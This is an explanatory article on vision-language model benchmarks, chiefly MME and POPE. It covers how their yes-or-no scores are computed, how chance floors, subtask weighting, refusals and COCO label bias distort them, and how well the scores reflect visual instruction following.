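# MME, POPE and related benchmarks for vision-language models: what they measure and how well their scores reflect visual instruction following

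## What is a vision-language model, and what does following a visual instruction involve?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. A person can give it a photograph of a shop shelf or a tax form and ask about it in ordinary words. Research papers also use "large vision-language model" (LVLM) and "multimodal large language model" (MLLM) for much the same thing. Since 2023, developers have reported progress largely through benchmark suites, which are fixed sets of images and questions with an answer key. Two of the best known are MME, which adds up scores on yes-or-no questions across 14 subtasks, and POPE, which consists of questions about whether a named object is in a picture.

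People who use a vision-language model usually want it to carry out a request about a picture, not just answer yes or no. Researchers call this ability visual instruction following. How well benchmark scores reflect it depends on how the models work, what a request requires, and what the scores measure.

### From picture to words

Most vision-language models have three parts: an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into small squares, called patches, and turns each one into a list of numbers, a visual token. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, worked with images of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 14 by 14, so that each image became 256 tokens. The connector (also "projector" or "merger") converts these tokens into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model then receives picture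 and request as one sequence and writes its answer piece by piece. In the notation of Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*,

p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; emb(q)])

where x is the image, q the question, a the answer, Z the visual tokens after the connector, emb(q) the tokens of the question, and f the language model. The square brackets mean only that one sequence follows the other.

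The language model in this design receives only the output of the encoder and connector, not the pixels. In a 224-pixel-wide photograph of a shelf two metres wide, each patch covers about 12 centimetres of shelf, so a whole price label can fit inside one. Reading text and charts requires fine detail, so Brown and colleagues doubled the height and width of their images before testing, which gave 1,024 tokens.

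The language model also has a language prior, which makes some answers more likely than others based on the wording and the model's general knowledge, before it uses the image. Lee and colleagues adapted GLM-5.2, a text-only language model, to process images by training only a connector of 50 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The combined system got 56.8% right on MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions with pictures. Without the pictures, it still got 42.3%, compared with 12.2% for random guessing.

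Not every current model has all three parts in this form. The developers of Kimi K3 trained its encoder from scratch together with the language model, and some other models have no encoder and take in the patches directly. Brown and colleagues compared these options by training every variant with the same data and total computing budget. Training the encoder separately beforehand helped little. Leaving the encoder out hurt performance on visual questions, most of all on reading text and charts, and enlarging the language model to make up for the lost parameters did not close the gap.

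### Visual instruction tuning

Joining an image encoder to a language model is not enough to make the combined model follow instructions. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model called LLaVA to do this, using examples that each contained an image, a request and a good answer. Few such examples existed, so they had GPT-4 write them. The version they used accepted only text, so they gave it human-written captions for each image, along with the names and coordinates of the objects, and had it write as though it could see the image. This produced 158,000 examples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 questions that require reasoning.

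Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first trained only the connector, a single matrix, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. They then trained the connector and language model together on the 158,000 examples and left the encoder unchanged. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) attributes most of LLaVA's behaviour to this training and little to its architecture, which is about as simple as such a design can be.

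One picture used to test LLaVA shows a man ironing clothes on the back of a taxi, with the question "What is unusual about this image?" LLaVA identified the ironing, while an earlier model, BLIP-2, captioned the picture instead of answering: "a man is sitting on the back of a yellow cab". On 90 questions about 30 images, LLaVA scored 85.1 with instruction tuning and 21.5 without it, where 100 would mean answers as good as those GPT-4 wrote from human descriptions of the images.

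That jump is large, but GPT-4 was also the judge, it never saw the images, and the questions came from the same procedure as the training data. LLaVA scored 67.3 on a more varied set of 24 images. The tuning clearly taught the model to answer in the way a request asks. It is harder to tell how much the tuning taught the model about interpreting images, and it may have done some harm. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, which introduced POPE, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) suspect that machine-written examples contain details that contradict the image and so mislead the models trained on them.

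Developers have since kept this recipe and added stages to it. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes first training only the connector on 67 billion tokens, then training the whole model on about two trillion. The model then goes through fine-tuning on worked reasoning, imitation of stronger models, and reinforcement learning.

### What one request demands

Suppose a shopper photographs a shelf and types, "List the items on this shelf that cost under 5 euros, cheapest first." A good reply must meet six requirements.

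1. Perceiving: the model has to find the products, read the labels and match each price to the right product.
2. Selecting what is relevant. The shelf below, the poster behind and everything at 5 euros or more stay out.
3. Reasoning, which here means comparing prices and sorting them, and perhaps working out what one jar costs in a "2 for 8 euros" offer.
4. Obeying the form: a list, in rising order of price.
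5. Adding nothing unsupported. The reply may not contain a jar of honey that is not there, or a price guessed from what honey usually costs.
6. Saying so when the image does not settle the matter, for instance because a bottle hides a label.

A reply can fail on any one of these and pass on the rest. A model that leaves out the item with the hidden label without saying so has invented nothing, but the shopper now believes the list is complete. LLaVA failed differently when Liu and colleagues showed it an open fridge and asked whether there was strawberry-flavoured yogurt. It answered yes, although the fridge contained only strawberries and yogurt as separate items.

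The sixth demand comes up more often than one might think. *VB* (2026), a benchmark about what can and cannot be seen in a photograph, cites Davis's argument that many questions about images have no answer even for someone with perfect eyesight, because the relevant fact is hidden, outside the frame or not visual at all. When blind people take photographs and ask questions about them, the photographs often lack the evidence for a confident answer. This demand is awkward to test because, as *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) points out, a model that can recognize a question as unanswerable when asked to judge it may still answer when simply asked the question.

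Researchers who build tests of instruction following have also encountered the difference between formatting a reply correctly and reading the image correctly. A model can produce a list in rising order, for example, while misreading every label. According to *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), an earlier test called MM-IFEval included both constraints on the text of the reply and constraints that depend on the image, and the team behind another test, VC-IFEval, complained that the field over-measures textual compliance.

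### Object hallucination and the COCO images

Much of the work on the fifth demand concerns object hallucination, which means stating or confirming that an object is in an image when it is not. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) used the term for captioning models that mentioned, say, a bench when the picture had none. In their main comparison, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions mentioned an object that was not in the image, depending on the model. They attributed the errors partly to the language prior. For example, one model described "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork" when there was no fork. A model that predicted objects from the image alone did not list a fork, but a model that predicted the next word from the preceding words alone ranked "fork" first.

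The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes objects that the image contradicts (intrinsic hallucination) from objects whose existence nobody can verify from the image (extrinsic hallucination). Li and colleagues studied only whole objects and left number, attributes and position for later work. Their definition therefore covers an invented jar of honey but not a misread price.

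Counting hallucinations requires knowing what is in each picture, and researchers have relied heavily on one collection for this. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) gathered 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes, with 2.5 million labelled objects, for *Microsoft COCO* (Common Objects in Context). They chose 91 classes that a four-year-old would recognise and released 80 of them in 2014. They held back hats, shoes and eyeglasses (too many of them), mirrors, windows, doors and street signs (hard to label), plates and desks (easy to confuse with bowls and dining tables), and blenders and hair brushes (too few). An average image contains 3.5 classes and 7.7 objects.

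Eight crowd workers checked each COCO image for object classes. A class went forward if any one of them marked it, and later stages removed false marks. Lin and colleagues estimate that this caught over 99% of the classes that belonged in the labels. They also report that experts, who were co-authors of the paper, often disagreed about whether an object was present. Some of this disagreement comes from differences in what people call an object. Rohrbach and colleagues noticed that people call many different things a "table" while COCO has only "dining table", so they added objects from the human captions to the labels.

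So COCO's labels provide good evidence about 80 kinds of object, including bottles and bananas, but almost none about anything else, such as jam, flour or price labels.

### Three answer formats

Benchmark questions come in three formats: yes or no, multiple choice, and free text. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *MME-Survey* that the first two, the closed formats, are popular because their results are easy to quantify. A program can check closed answers against a key, but free text needs a person or another language model to mark it, and Fu and colleagues warn that language models mark inaccurately. They also object that a correct answer in a closed format doesn't show the reasoning behind it.

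Only the free-text request about the shelf makes all six demands at once. The yes/no and multiple-choice questions already specify the relevant items and the form of the answer, and they usually give the model no way to reply that the label is unreadable. They are also easier to get right by luck. A model that guesses has a 50% chance of being right on "Is there a jar of honey under 5 euros?" and a 25% chance on "Which of these four is cheapest?"

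### Counting right answers

Every common measure for yes-or-no questions about objects comes from two counts: how often the model says "yes" when the object is present, and how often it says "yes" when the object is absent. The table uses invented numbers for three models, each asked 50 questions about present objects and 50 about absent ones.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" when present (of 50) | 45 | 35 | 50 |
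| "Yes" when absent (of 50) | 15 | 5 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Precision | 75% | 87.5% | 50% |
| Recall (hit rate) | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| F1 | 81.8% | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Yes rate | 60% | 40% | 100% |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of questions about present objects that the model answers "yes". F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Hit rate is another name for recall, as *GeoContext* (2026) notes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of questions about absent objects that the model answers "yes". The yes rate is the share of all answers that are "yes".

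Models A and B each make 20 mistakes, but A's F1 is four points higher. F1 doesn't count correct "no" answers, so it favours a model that leans towards "yes". Model C answers "yes" to every question and still has an F1 of 66.7%. Li and colleagues found similar behaviour in a real model from 2023, mPLUG-Owl, which answered "yes" to 96% of the questions in one POPE setting and had an accuracy of 53.3% and an F1 of 68.1%.

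Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the ability to tell the cases apart from the readiness to say "yes". *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) gives the two formulas, with H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate, and z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of 0 means no discrimination, and a negative c means a bias towards "yes". Models A and B both have a d′ of about 1.8, but their c values are −0.38 and +0.38, so they differ only in how readily they answer "yes". Their equal accuracies don't show this difference, and their different F1 scores wrongly suggest that one model is better.

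### Construct validity

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the ability it targets. Cronbach and Meehl introduced the idea in psychology in 1955 for attributes, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity differs from reliability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats wrong answer keys and leaked test questions as reliability problems, but a benchmark free of both could still measure something other than its name suggests. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, not to the test itself, so POPE scores might be good evidence of how well a model recognises common objects but poor evidence of how it handles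 shopping lists.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists several kinds of evidence for judging whether a test is valid. One is content, or whether the test covers the whole ability rather than only the part that is easy to measure. Another is agreement with an outside criterion. A third is correlation with other tests, which should be high for tests of related abilities and low for tests of unrelated ones. Psychologists call these convergent and discriminant evidence. The processes that test-takers use also matter. If a model answers a visual question equally well without the picture, its correct answers are not evidence that it can see.

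Benchmark makers often skip this work. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks, some of which included images. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The reviewers advise measuring each component of an ability separately. For visual instructions, that would mean something like a score for each of the six demands.

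Correlations between benchmarks can also mislead. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. A shared answer and scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). For example, a multiple-choice test of whether models refuse harmful requests grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with free-text tests of refusal. The sharpest divide was between benchmarks scored by a language model and all the others. The study covered concepts such as reasoning and refusal, not vision, but if two yes-or-no suites agree on which vision-language model is best, their shared format may account for some of the agreement.

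The psychometrician Michael Kane treats validation as a chain of inferences, a scheme that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also sets out. For yes-or-no questions about objects, the first inference is scoring, which takes a "yes" that matches the answer key to be correct and so requires the key to be correct. The second is generalisation, from these objects and photographs to others like them. The third is extrapolation, from those questions to what people ask for in practice, such as a list of cheap groceries in order of price. Any decision to trust the model with the shopping depends on this third inference.

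## How does MME turn yes-or-no answers into a score?

MME contains 2,374 yes-or-no questions about 1,187 images. A model gets one score for perception, out of 2,000, and one for cognition, out of 800. *MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark and reported results for 30 models. The version published at NeurIPS (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has the same 14 subtasks.

### Aims and subtasks

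Fu and colleagues were unhappy with the tests then in use. Developers might already have trained their models on the older captioning and question-answering datasets. One open-ended test had only 50 images. POPE and other tests of a single ability could not give a comprehensive picture. They set four aims for their own benchmark:

1. It should cover both perception, which means recognising things in the image, and cognition, which means combining what the image shows with the language model's knowledge to work out an answer.
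2. As little as possible should come from public datasets, because models may have seen that material in training.
3. Instructions should be short and natural, and the same for every model, so that nobody has to hunt for the wording that suits a particular one.
4. Replies should be easy to count. The authors thought that marking by people or by GPT could be inaccurate and subjective.

The 14 subtasks differ a great deal in size.

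| Subtask | Images | What the questions are about |
|---|---|---|
| *Perception* | | |
| Existence | 30 | Whether an object is in the picture |
| Count | 30 | How many there are |
| Position | 30 | Where objects are in relation to each other |
| Colour | 30 | What colour an object is |
| OCR (optical character recognition) | 20 | What a piece of text in the picture says |
| Posters | 147 | Which film a poster belongs to |
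| Celebrities | 170 | The name of an actor inside a red box |
| Scenes | 200 | What kind of place the picture shows |
| Landmarks | 200 | Which landmark it is |
| Artworks | 200 | Facts about a work of art |
| *Cognition* | | |
| Commonsense reasoning | 70 | Everyday knowledge, such as whether a down jacket suits cold weather |
| Numerical calculation | 20 | Simple sums written in the picture |
| Text translation | 20 | The English for Chinese words in the picture |
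| Code reasoning | 20 | What a short piece of code does |

Posters, celebrities, scenes, landmarks and artworks account for 917 of the 1,187 images. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that these five subtasks depend more on a model's knowledge than the other perception subtasks do. For example, a model may see a tower clearly but not know its name.

Each image comes with two questions, and the right answer is "yes" to one and "no" to the other. In the celebrity subtask, for example, each question asks whether the actor in the box has a certain name, and one of the names is wrong. Every question ends with "Please answer yes or no." The questions are paired on the reasoning that a model that gets both right has probably understood the image, while a model that gets only one right may have guessed.

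Fu and colleagues wrote all the questions and answers by hand, but took the images for all ten perception subtasks, 89% of all the images, from public datasets, including COCO. They argue that a model which has seen a COCO photograph in training still has not seen their questions about it. New questions rule out memorised answers, but familiar pictures may help in other ways. *A Challenger to GPT-4V?* (2023) compared OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Pro with Sphinx, an open model. Sphinx scored 153.3 on position, against 95.0 for GPT-4V and 90.0 for Gemini, and led in most of the perception subtasks. These results did not quite match the ranking suggested by the paper's hand-picked examples. The paper's tentative explanation is that MME's perception images resemble the public data in Sphinx's training set.

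### From answers to points

Each subtask has two measures. Accuracy is the percentage of questions that the model answers correctly. Accuracy+ is the percentage of images for which it answers both questions correctly. The score for the subtask is their sum:

score = accuracy + accuracy+

The maximum is 200. Ten perception subtasks therefore give 2,000 points and four cognition subtasks give 800.

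Adding two percentages that overlap looks odd, but the rule becomes clearer for a single image. In a subtask with n images, a pair with both answers right earns 200/n points, a pair with one right earns 50/n, and a pair with none right earns nothing. Half the answers thus bring a quarter of the points. With k for the number of right answers in a pair, the same formula is

score = 200 × the average of (k/2)²

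A model can score a fair number of points without looking at the images. Random guessing gets about 50% of the questions and 25% of the pairs right, which gives 75 points per subtask and 1,050 over all 14. Always answering "yes" gets exactly one answer in each pair right, for an accuracy of 50% and an accuracy+ of 0, which gives 50 points per subtask and 700 in total. A model that ignores the image and says "yes" with probability p can expect 50 + 100p(1 − p) points per subtask, so its score falls as it leans towards either answer, whereas its F1 rises as it says "yes" more often.

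Because of these floors, a model with 1,400 points, half of the maximum, is only a fifth of the way from coin-flipping to a perfect score.

Several models in the 2023 results gave constant or nearly constant answers. mPLUG-Owl had an accuracy of 50% and an accuracy+ of 0 on both counting and position. PandaGPT had the same scores on counting, position, colour and OCR. Accuracy alone would not distinguish these results from random guessing. Fu and colleagues attribute such results to models repeatedly answering "yes" and so confirming whatever the question mentions. Constantly answering "no" would produce the same scores, but mPLUG-Owl's tendency to say "yes" on POPE makes their explanation plausible.

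The score also reflects milder biases toward yes or no. If a model's mistakes fell at random, its accuracy+ would be roughly the square of its accuracy. InstructBLIP answered 53% of the position questions correctly, which would give an accuracy+ of about 28%, but its actual accuracy+ was 13%. On numerical calculation, 25 of the 30 models, including LLaVA with 42.5, scored below the 75 expected from random guessing.

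Accuracy+ mostly repeats accuracy for strong models, because its possible range narrows as accuracy rises. A model with 50% accuracy can have an accuracy+ anywhere from 0 to 50%, while one with 95% accuracy must have an accuracy+ between 90% and 95%. On the existence subtask, LLaVA and several other models scored 95% on accuracy and 90% on accuracy+.

### What one answer is worth

Every subtask is worth up to 200 points whatever its size, so a wrong answer matters more in a smaller subtask. In a subtask with n images, a wrong answer lowers the score by 150/n points if the other answer in the pair is right, and by 50/n if the other is wrong too. When the other answer is right, a model loses 7.5 points for an error in OCR, which has 20 images, 5 in each of the four COCO subtasks, and 0.75 in landmarks, which has 200 images.

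OCR, calculation, translation and code have 80 images in total, or 7% of the benchmark's images, but carry 29% of the points. Weighting subtasks equally is defensible, since scenes, landmarks and artworks would otherwise make up half of the result. But it also means that a few images can change a model's rank. In the 2023 perception ranking, LLaVA came fifth with 1531.31 points and XComposer-VL sixth with 1528.45. XComposer-VL would have ranked ahead if it had answered both questions correctly for one more OCR image.

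The *MME* project's leaderboard adds perception and cognition scores into a single total out of 2,800. MiniCPM-V 2.6 ranks above RBDash v1.2, with 2365.88 points to 2333.57. On text translation, which uses 20 images of Chinese text, MiniCPM-V scored 185 and RBDash scored 80. Without that subtask, RBDash would lead by about 73 points.

Luck also affects scores more in small subtasks. If a model answers by coin flip, its score has a standard deviation of 75/√n, where n is the number of images. That is about 17 points with 20 images and 5 points with 200. In their later survey, Fu and colleagues warn that benchmarks with few questions have high variance and can lead to unreliable conclusions.

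### GPT-4V and the celebrities

In 2023, GPT-4V came first on MME's poster and OCR subtasks and in cognition as a whole. It came tenth in perception, with 1409.43 points, because it refused to identify people and so scored 0 on the celebrity subtask.

MME's scoring has no category for a refusal, so declining to answer is worse than guessing. If GPT-4V had matched the tenth-best model's 150.29 points on celebrities, it would have reached 1559.72 and come fourth, less than half a point behind Sphinx. Even answering "yes" to every celebrity question, regardless of the picture, would have earned it 50 points and eighth place.

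The celebrity subtask also decided the comparison between GPT-4V and Gemini. *A Challenger to GPT-4V?* gives Gemini 1933.4 points in total and GPT-4V 1926.6, and attributes Gemini's win to a more balanced performance. But Gemini scored 147.4 on celebrities, where GPT-4V scored zero, and GPT-4V led by about 140 points over the other 13 subtasks.

Examples in the same paper suggest that the zero reflects a policy against identifying people more than GPT-4V's visual ability. Asked to name a footballer in a pink shirt and his team, GPT-4V declined to name him but concluded from the shirt and its sponsor that the team was Inter Miami. Gemini identified him as Lionel Messi and said he played for Paris Saint-Germain. GPT-4V did name Taylor Swift in another picture, so it did not apply the policy consistently. Such refusals would hinder someone sorting old film stills but might be welcome to someone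 whose photograph a stranger has uploaded, so whether they are a fault depends on who is asking and why.

The perception total therefore combines at least three things: visual ability, knowledge of famous people and places, and the developer's restrictions on what the model can say. Adding the subtask scores treats points from all three as interchangeable and makes the result depend on which subtasks are included. A benchmark without actors would have ranked GPT-4V higher, and one with more counting and less art would have produced another order. *Evaluating and Advancing Multimodal Large Language Models in Perception Ability Lens* (2024) notes that MME and two other broad suites, MMBench and SEED-Bench, disagree about which models are best and worst. The total is useful as a rough index, but the 14 separate scores are more informative for almost any practical purpose.

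### MME and the demands of an instruction

MME covers perception best of the six demands in the shopper's request for a list of cheap groceries. It has questions on existence, position and text, although only 20 images involve reading in English. The cognition subtasks add some basic reasoning, and Fu and colleagues deliberately chose easy sums, translations and code for them.

The rest of the shopper's request has little or no counterpart in MME. A model hardly ever has to select what is relevant, because the question names the object or a red box marks the person. It also never has to produce anything beyond a yes or no. In the translation and calculation subtasks, it only accepts or rejects an answer it is given. No question requires a list, a particular order or a limit on length.

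MME tests only part of object hallucination. Its "no" questions test whether a model will confirm something false when the question suggests it, but not whether the model would mention an absent object, such as a jar of honey, unprompted. Because every question has a definite answer, MME also never tests whether a model admits that a picture doesn't contain enough information to answer. A model that said so would lose points, as GPT-4V did.

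Fu and colleagues discuss instruction following as the first of four common problems in their results, but they use the term narrowly. A reply that does not begin with "yes" or "no" counts as wrong, and some models made a statement about the picture instead. The score does not separate these replies from misread images. MiniGPT-4, for instance, got none of the 40 translation questions right. Random or constant answers would have got about half of them right, so it most likely failed to answer in the required form, but the table shows only a zero. The paper also describes a model that worked out a sum correctly and then gave the wrong answer, which the score counts like any other error.

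The marking software can affect the score. According to the survey by Fu and colleagues, the MME benchmarks use scripts that find the answer in a reply by pattern matching, which may fail if the output is messy. VLMEvalKit, an evaluation toolkit, can use a language model to extract the "yes" or "no". It could therefore accept a reply such as "There are three bananas, so yes", which is wrong under the original rule. Two published MME scores are comparable only if the replies were marked the same way.

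MME's designers also tried multiple-choice questions, but dropped them because the models of the time seemed unable to follow such complex instructions. This was sensible for a test of perception, since trouble with the format would have obscured what the models could see. They kept the instructions as simple as they could, so a high MME score is evidence that a model can follow one very simple instruction. The score was never meant to show much more about instruction following.

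### Later members of the MME family

Models soon became able to handle multiple choice, and the successors to MME use it. In *MME-RealWorld*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count MME among the benchmarks whose small size makes scores fluctuate. They also criticize some existing tests because top models had reached 80% to 90% on them, with narrow margins between models. Their benchmark has 29,429 questions in 43 subtasks, with at least 100 questions in each, so a single answer can change a subtask's accuracy by no more than one percentage point. The 13,366 images show street signs, satellite views, financial charts, surveillance footage and traffic. They average about 2,000 by 1,500 pixels, and the object in question may fill no more than a tenth of the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which they list at 76.0 on MME, got 24.9% right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five options.

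The fifth option, E, is for questions with no right answer among the other four. It is correct in at most 5% of cases, but nearly all the models chose it far more often. The larger models tended to pick E when they were unsure, while small ones leaned towards A. Zhang and colleagues suggest either that the models could not find small objects or that their developers had made them cautious to avoid hallucinations. E is the first option in this family of benchmarks that lets a model give something other than a definite answer. It is still limited, because picking E means that none of the other answers is right, not that the model is unable to tell.

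MME-RealWorld also shows how weighting can change a ranking. It reports one average that counts every question equally and another that counts every domain equally. On perception, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beats InternLM-XComposer2.5 by 52.9% to 52.5% on the first but loses by 47.7% to 48.5% on the second. Commercial models still refused some questions over privacy or harmful content, and some open models didn't answer with a single letter as asked but kept writing until they reached the length limit. At least two researchers checked each MME-RealWorld question. Even so, *DatBench* (2026), which filters faulty items out of existing benchmarks, discarded up to 42% of the questions in some of them for low resolution and wrong or ambiguous annotations, and gives MME-RealWorld's driving questions as its example.

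*Video-MME-v2* (2026) credits MME with introducing paired scoring and extends it to groups of four questions about one video, with eight options per question. In groups that test one skill in several ways, a model with N right answers earns (N/4)² of the points, just as it earns (N/2)² for a pair in MME. Guessing earns about 4% of the maximum in these four-question groups, compared with 37.5% in MME. Other groups follow a chain of reasoning step by step, and answers after the first mistake earn nothing. The team also gave Gemini 3 Pro the questions without the video and removed those it could answer from the text alone.

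Gemini 3 Pro was the best model in that test, with 66.1% of single questions right and a group score of 49.4, while human experts scored 90.7. Much of the drop from 66.1 to 49.4 comes from the squared rule, since a model with 66% accuracy and randomly scattered mistakes would also score about 49. *Video-MME-v2* treats the drop as a sign that the model is inconsistent across related questions. Gemini's low group score does show that its mistakes were not concentrated in a few difficult videos.

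Two other related benchmarks go beyond closed answers. *MME-Emotion* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores a model's recognition of emotions separately from its written reasoning. The best results among 20 models were 39.3% for recognition and 56.0% for reasoning. *MME-Unify* (Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests models that produce images as well as text, and includes tasks that require both. Xie and colleagues evaluated 17 such models and named instruction following as one of the areas with the most room for improvement.

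## How does POPE test whether a model sees objects that are not there?

Every question in POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) has the form "Is there a dog in the image?", with any of COCO's 80 objects in place of the dog. Half the questions are about an object that is in the image, and half are about one that isn't. Li and colleagues designed POPE in 2023 to replace CHAIR, an older measure that counts the objects a model mentions in its captions that aren't in the image.

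### CHAIR

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) comes from the 2018 work on captioning models by Rohrbach and colleagues. It has two versions, one for single objects ("instances") and one for whole sentences:

CHAIR-I = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR-S = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

Lower scores are better for both CHAIR-I and CHAIR-S. One of the 2018 models wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" about a picture without a bench. The caption mentions three COCO objects (person, cell phone and bench), so its CHAIR-I is 1/3 and its CHAIR-S is 1.

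A program counts the objects a caption mentions. It splits the caption into words, makes plurals singular and looks each word up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. It needs a special rule for "hot dog", which would otherwise count as a dog. Objects outside the 80 don't count, so a model could invent a jar of honey without changing its score.

Rohrbach and colleagues also had crowd workers rate five models' captions of 500 images from 1 to 5. Standard caption scores correlated with these ratings at 0.25 to 0.28, and adding CHAIR raised the correlations to between 0.28 and 0.32. So invented objects mattered to the raters, but CHAIR accounts for only a small part of what they liked.

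Li and colleagues ran CHAIR on five instruction-tuned models, using 2,000 COCO images and two prompts with nearly the same meaning, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image".

| Model | CHAIR-I, "short caption" | Average length | CHAIR-I, "brief description" | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 14.8% | 35.8 | 30.2% | 98.5 |
| LLaVA | 10.5% | 64.3 | 18.8% | 90.7 |
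| MultiModal-GPT | 11.1% | 11.6 | 18.2% | 45.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 6.7% | 24.7 | 9.2% | 116.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 2.6% | 8.5 | 2.5% | 7.5 |

LLaVA's CHAIR-I rose from 10.5% with the first prompt to 18.8% with the second, and its CHAIR-S rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. It did slightly better than MultiModal-GPT with the first prompt and slightly worse with the second.

Longer captions seem to be the main reason. Rohrbach and colleagues had found no obvious link between length and hallucination, but their captions averaged only nine words. In *Measuring the Measurers*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that changing the prompt from "Describe the image" to "Provide a description of the image" cut the captions of one version of InstructBLIP from 105 words to 10, and its CHAIR score from 15.1% to 3.7%. For LLaVA-1.5, a successor to LLaVA, *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention*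 (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a CHAIR-S of 46.2% with a maximum output of 512 tokens and 21.0% with a maximum of 64. The shorter captions also mentioned fewer of the objects actually in the pictures (66.3%, down from 80.3%). CHAIR ignores such omissions, so a model that wrote only "a person" under every photograph of people would get a perfect score.

Li and colleagues call CHAIR unstable for these reasons, and add that its matching rules can produce errors on the freer style of newer models. The criticism about instability is only partly fair. LLaVA's longer descriptions did contain a larger share of false objects, and CHAIR measured that correctly. Users who asked for such descriptions would have seen those errors. But a ranking by CHAIR means little unless every model gets the same prompt and writes at a similar length.

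### Which objects models invent

Before building POPE, Li and colleagues looked at which objects the models had hallucinated. They suspected two kinds: objects that are common in COCO, and objects that often appear together with something in the picture, as a keyboard does with a laptop. To test this they used a hit ratio:

HR@k = the average over images of (hallucinated objects that are in the top k) / (all hallucinated objects)

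For common objects, the top k are the k most frequent in COCO. The ten most frequent, an eighth of the 80, made up between 42% and 55% of the hallucinated objects in an average image, depending on the model. The top 30 made up 67% to 75%. (InstructBLIP was not part of this analysis.)

Li and colleagues took images that contain a dining table and ranked the other objects by how often they appear with one. The ten most frequent objects accounted for 56% to 66% of the hallucinations, and the top 30 for 83% to 91%. The top ten accounted for 60% to 76% for images with cars and 52% to 59% for images with chairs.

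Li and colleagues attribute this pattern to visual instruction tuning, because most of the tuning data came from COCO images and shared COCO's imbalance. However, they counted objects in COCO, not in each model's training data, and they did not retrain any model on more balanced data. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues had also found that nearly all the captioning models they tested hallucinated dining tables more than any other object, often after the words "sitting" or "top". Those models were trained on COCO captions before visual instruction tuning existed. Training on COCO in any form, or common patterns in language, could therefore produce much the same errors.

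Later models show the pattern too. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined the scores a model gives to possible next words while it writes a caption. When the picture contained a remote control but no TV or laptop, the model gave "TV" and "laptop" higher scores than other absent objects.

### How POPE builds its questions

POPE's questions come directly from COCO's labels. *RePOPE* (2025), which re-examines POPE's answer key, clearly describes the sampling.

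1. Pick 500 images at random from COCO's 2014 validation set, out of those with at least three labelled objects.
2. For each image, take three objects that are in the labels. The right answer for these is "yes".
3. Take three of the 80 objects that are not in the labels. The right answer for these is "no".
4. Put each object into the question "Is there a … in the image?" and look for "yes" or "no" in the model's reply.

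Step 3 has three versions. Random sampling picks three absent objects at random. Popular sampling picks the three absent objects that are most frequent in the whole dataset. Adversarial sampling picks the three absent objects that most often appear alongside the objects in the image. *RePOPE* (2025) notes that the images and the "yes" questions are the same in all three versions.

In a slide presentation about the POPE paper, Sayera, Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the test with a photograph of a person, a bicycle and a bus.

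| Sampling | Present objects | Absent objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random | person, bicycle, bus | sheep, broccoli, tennis racket |
| Popular | person, bicycle, bus | dining table, chair, cup |
| Adversarial | person, bicycle, bus | dining table, motorcycle, truck |

A model can rule out broccoli in a street scene with little use of the image, but it has to check the image for a motorcycle or a truck because either could easily be there. The dining table is a stranger choice for a street, and was probably included because so many of COCO's photographs of people also contain one.

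A few objects recur often in the adversarial questions. In the first 100 questions of the published set, 11 of the 50 absent objects are cars and 7 are dining tables. One of the seven dining table questions is about a picture that shows a person, a spoon and a fork but has no dining table label, so the answer marked correct depends on how carefully COCO's workers labelled tables. The fixed template also produces some odd English, such as "Is there a skis in the image?"

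Each of POPE's three versions asks six questions about each of 500 images, which makes 3,000 questions per version and 9,000 in all. Researchers still use POPE in this form, as *ESC* (2026) shows. All three versions share the same 1,500 "yes" questions, so there are at most 6,000 different questions. Averaging the three versions therefore adds variety only in the questions about absent objects.

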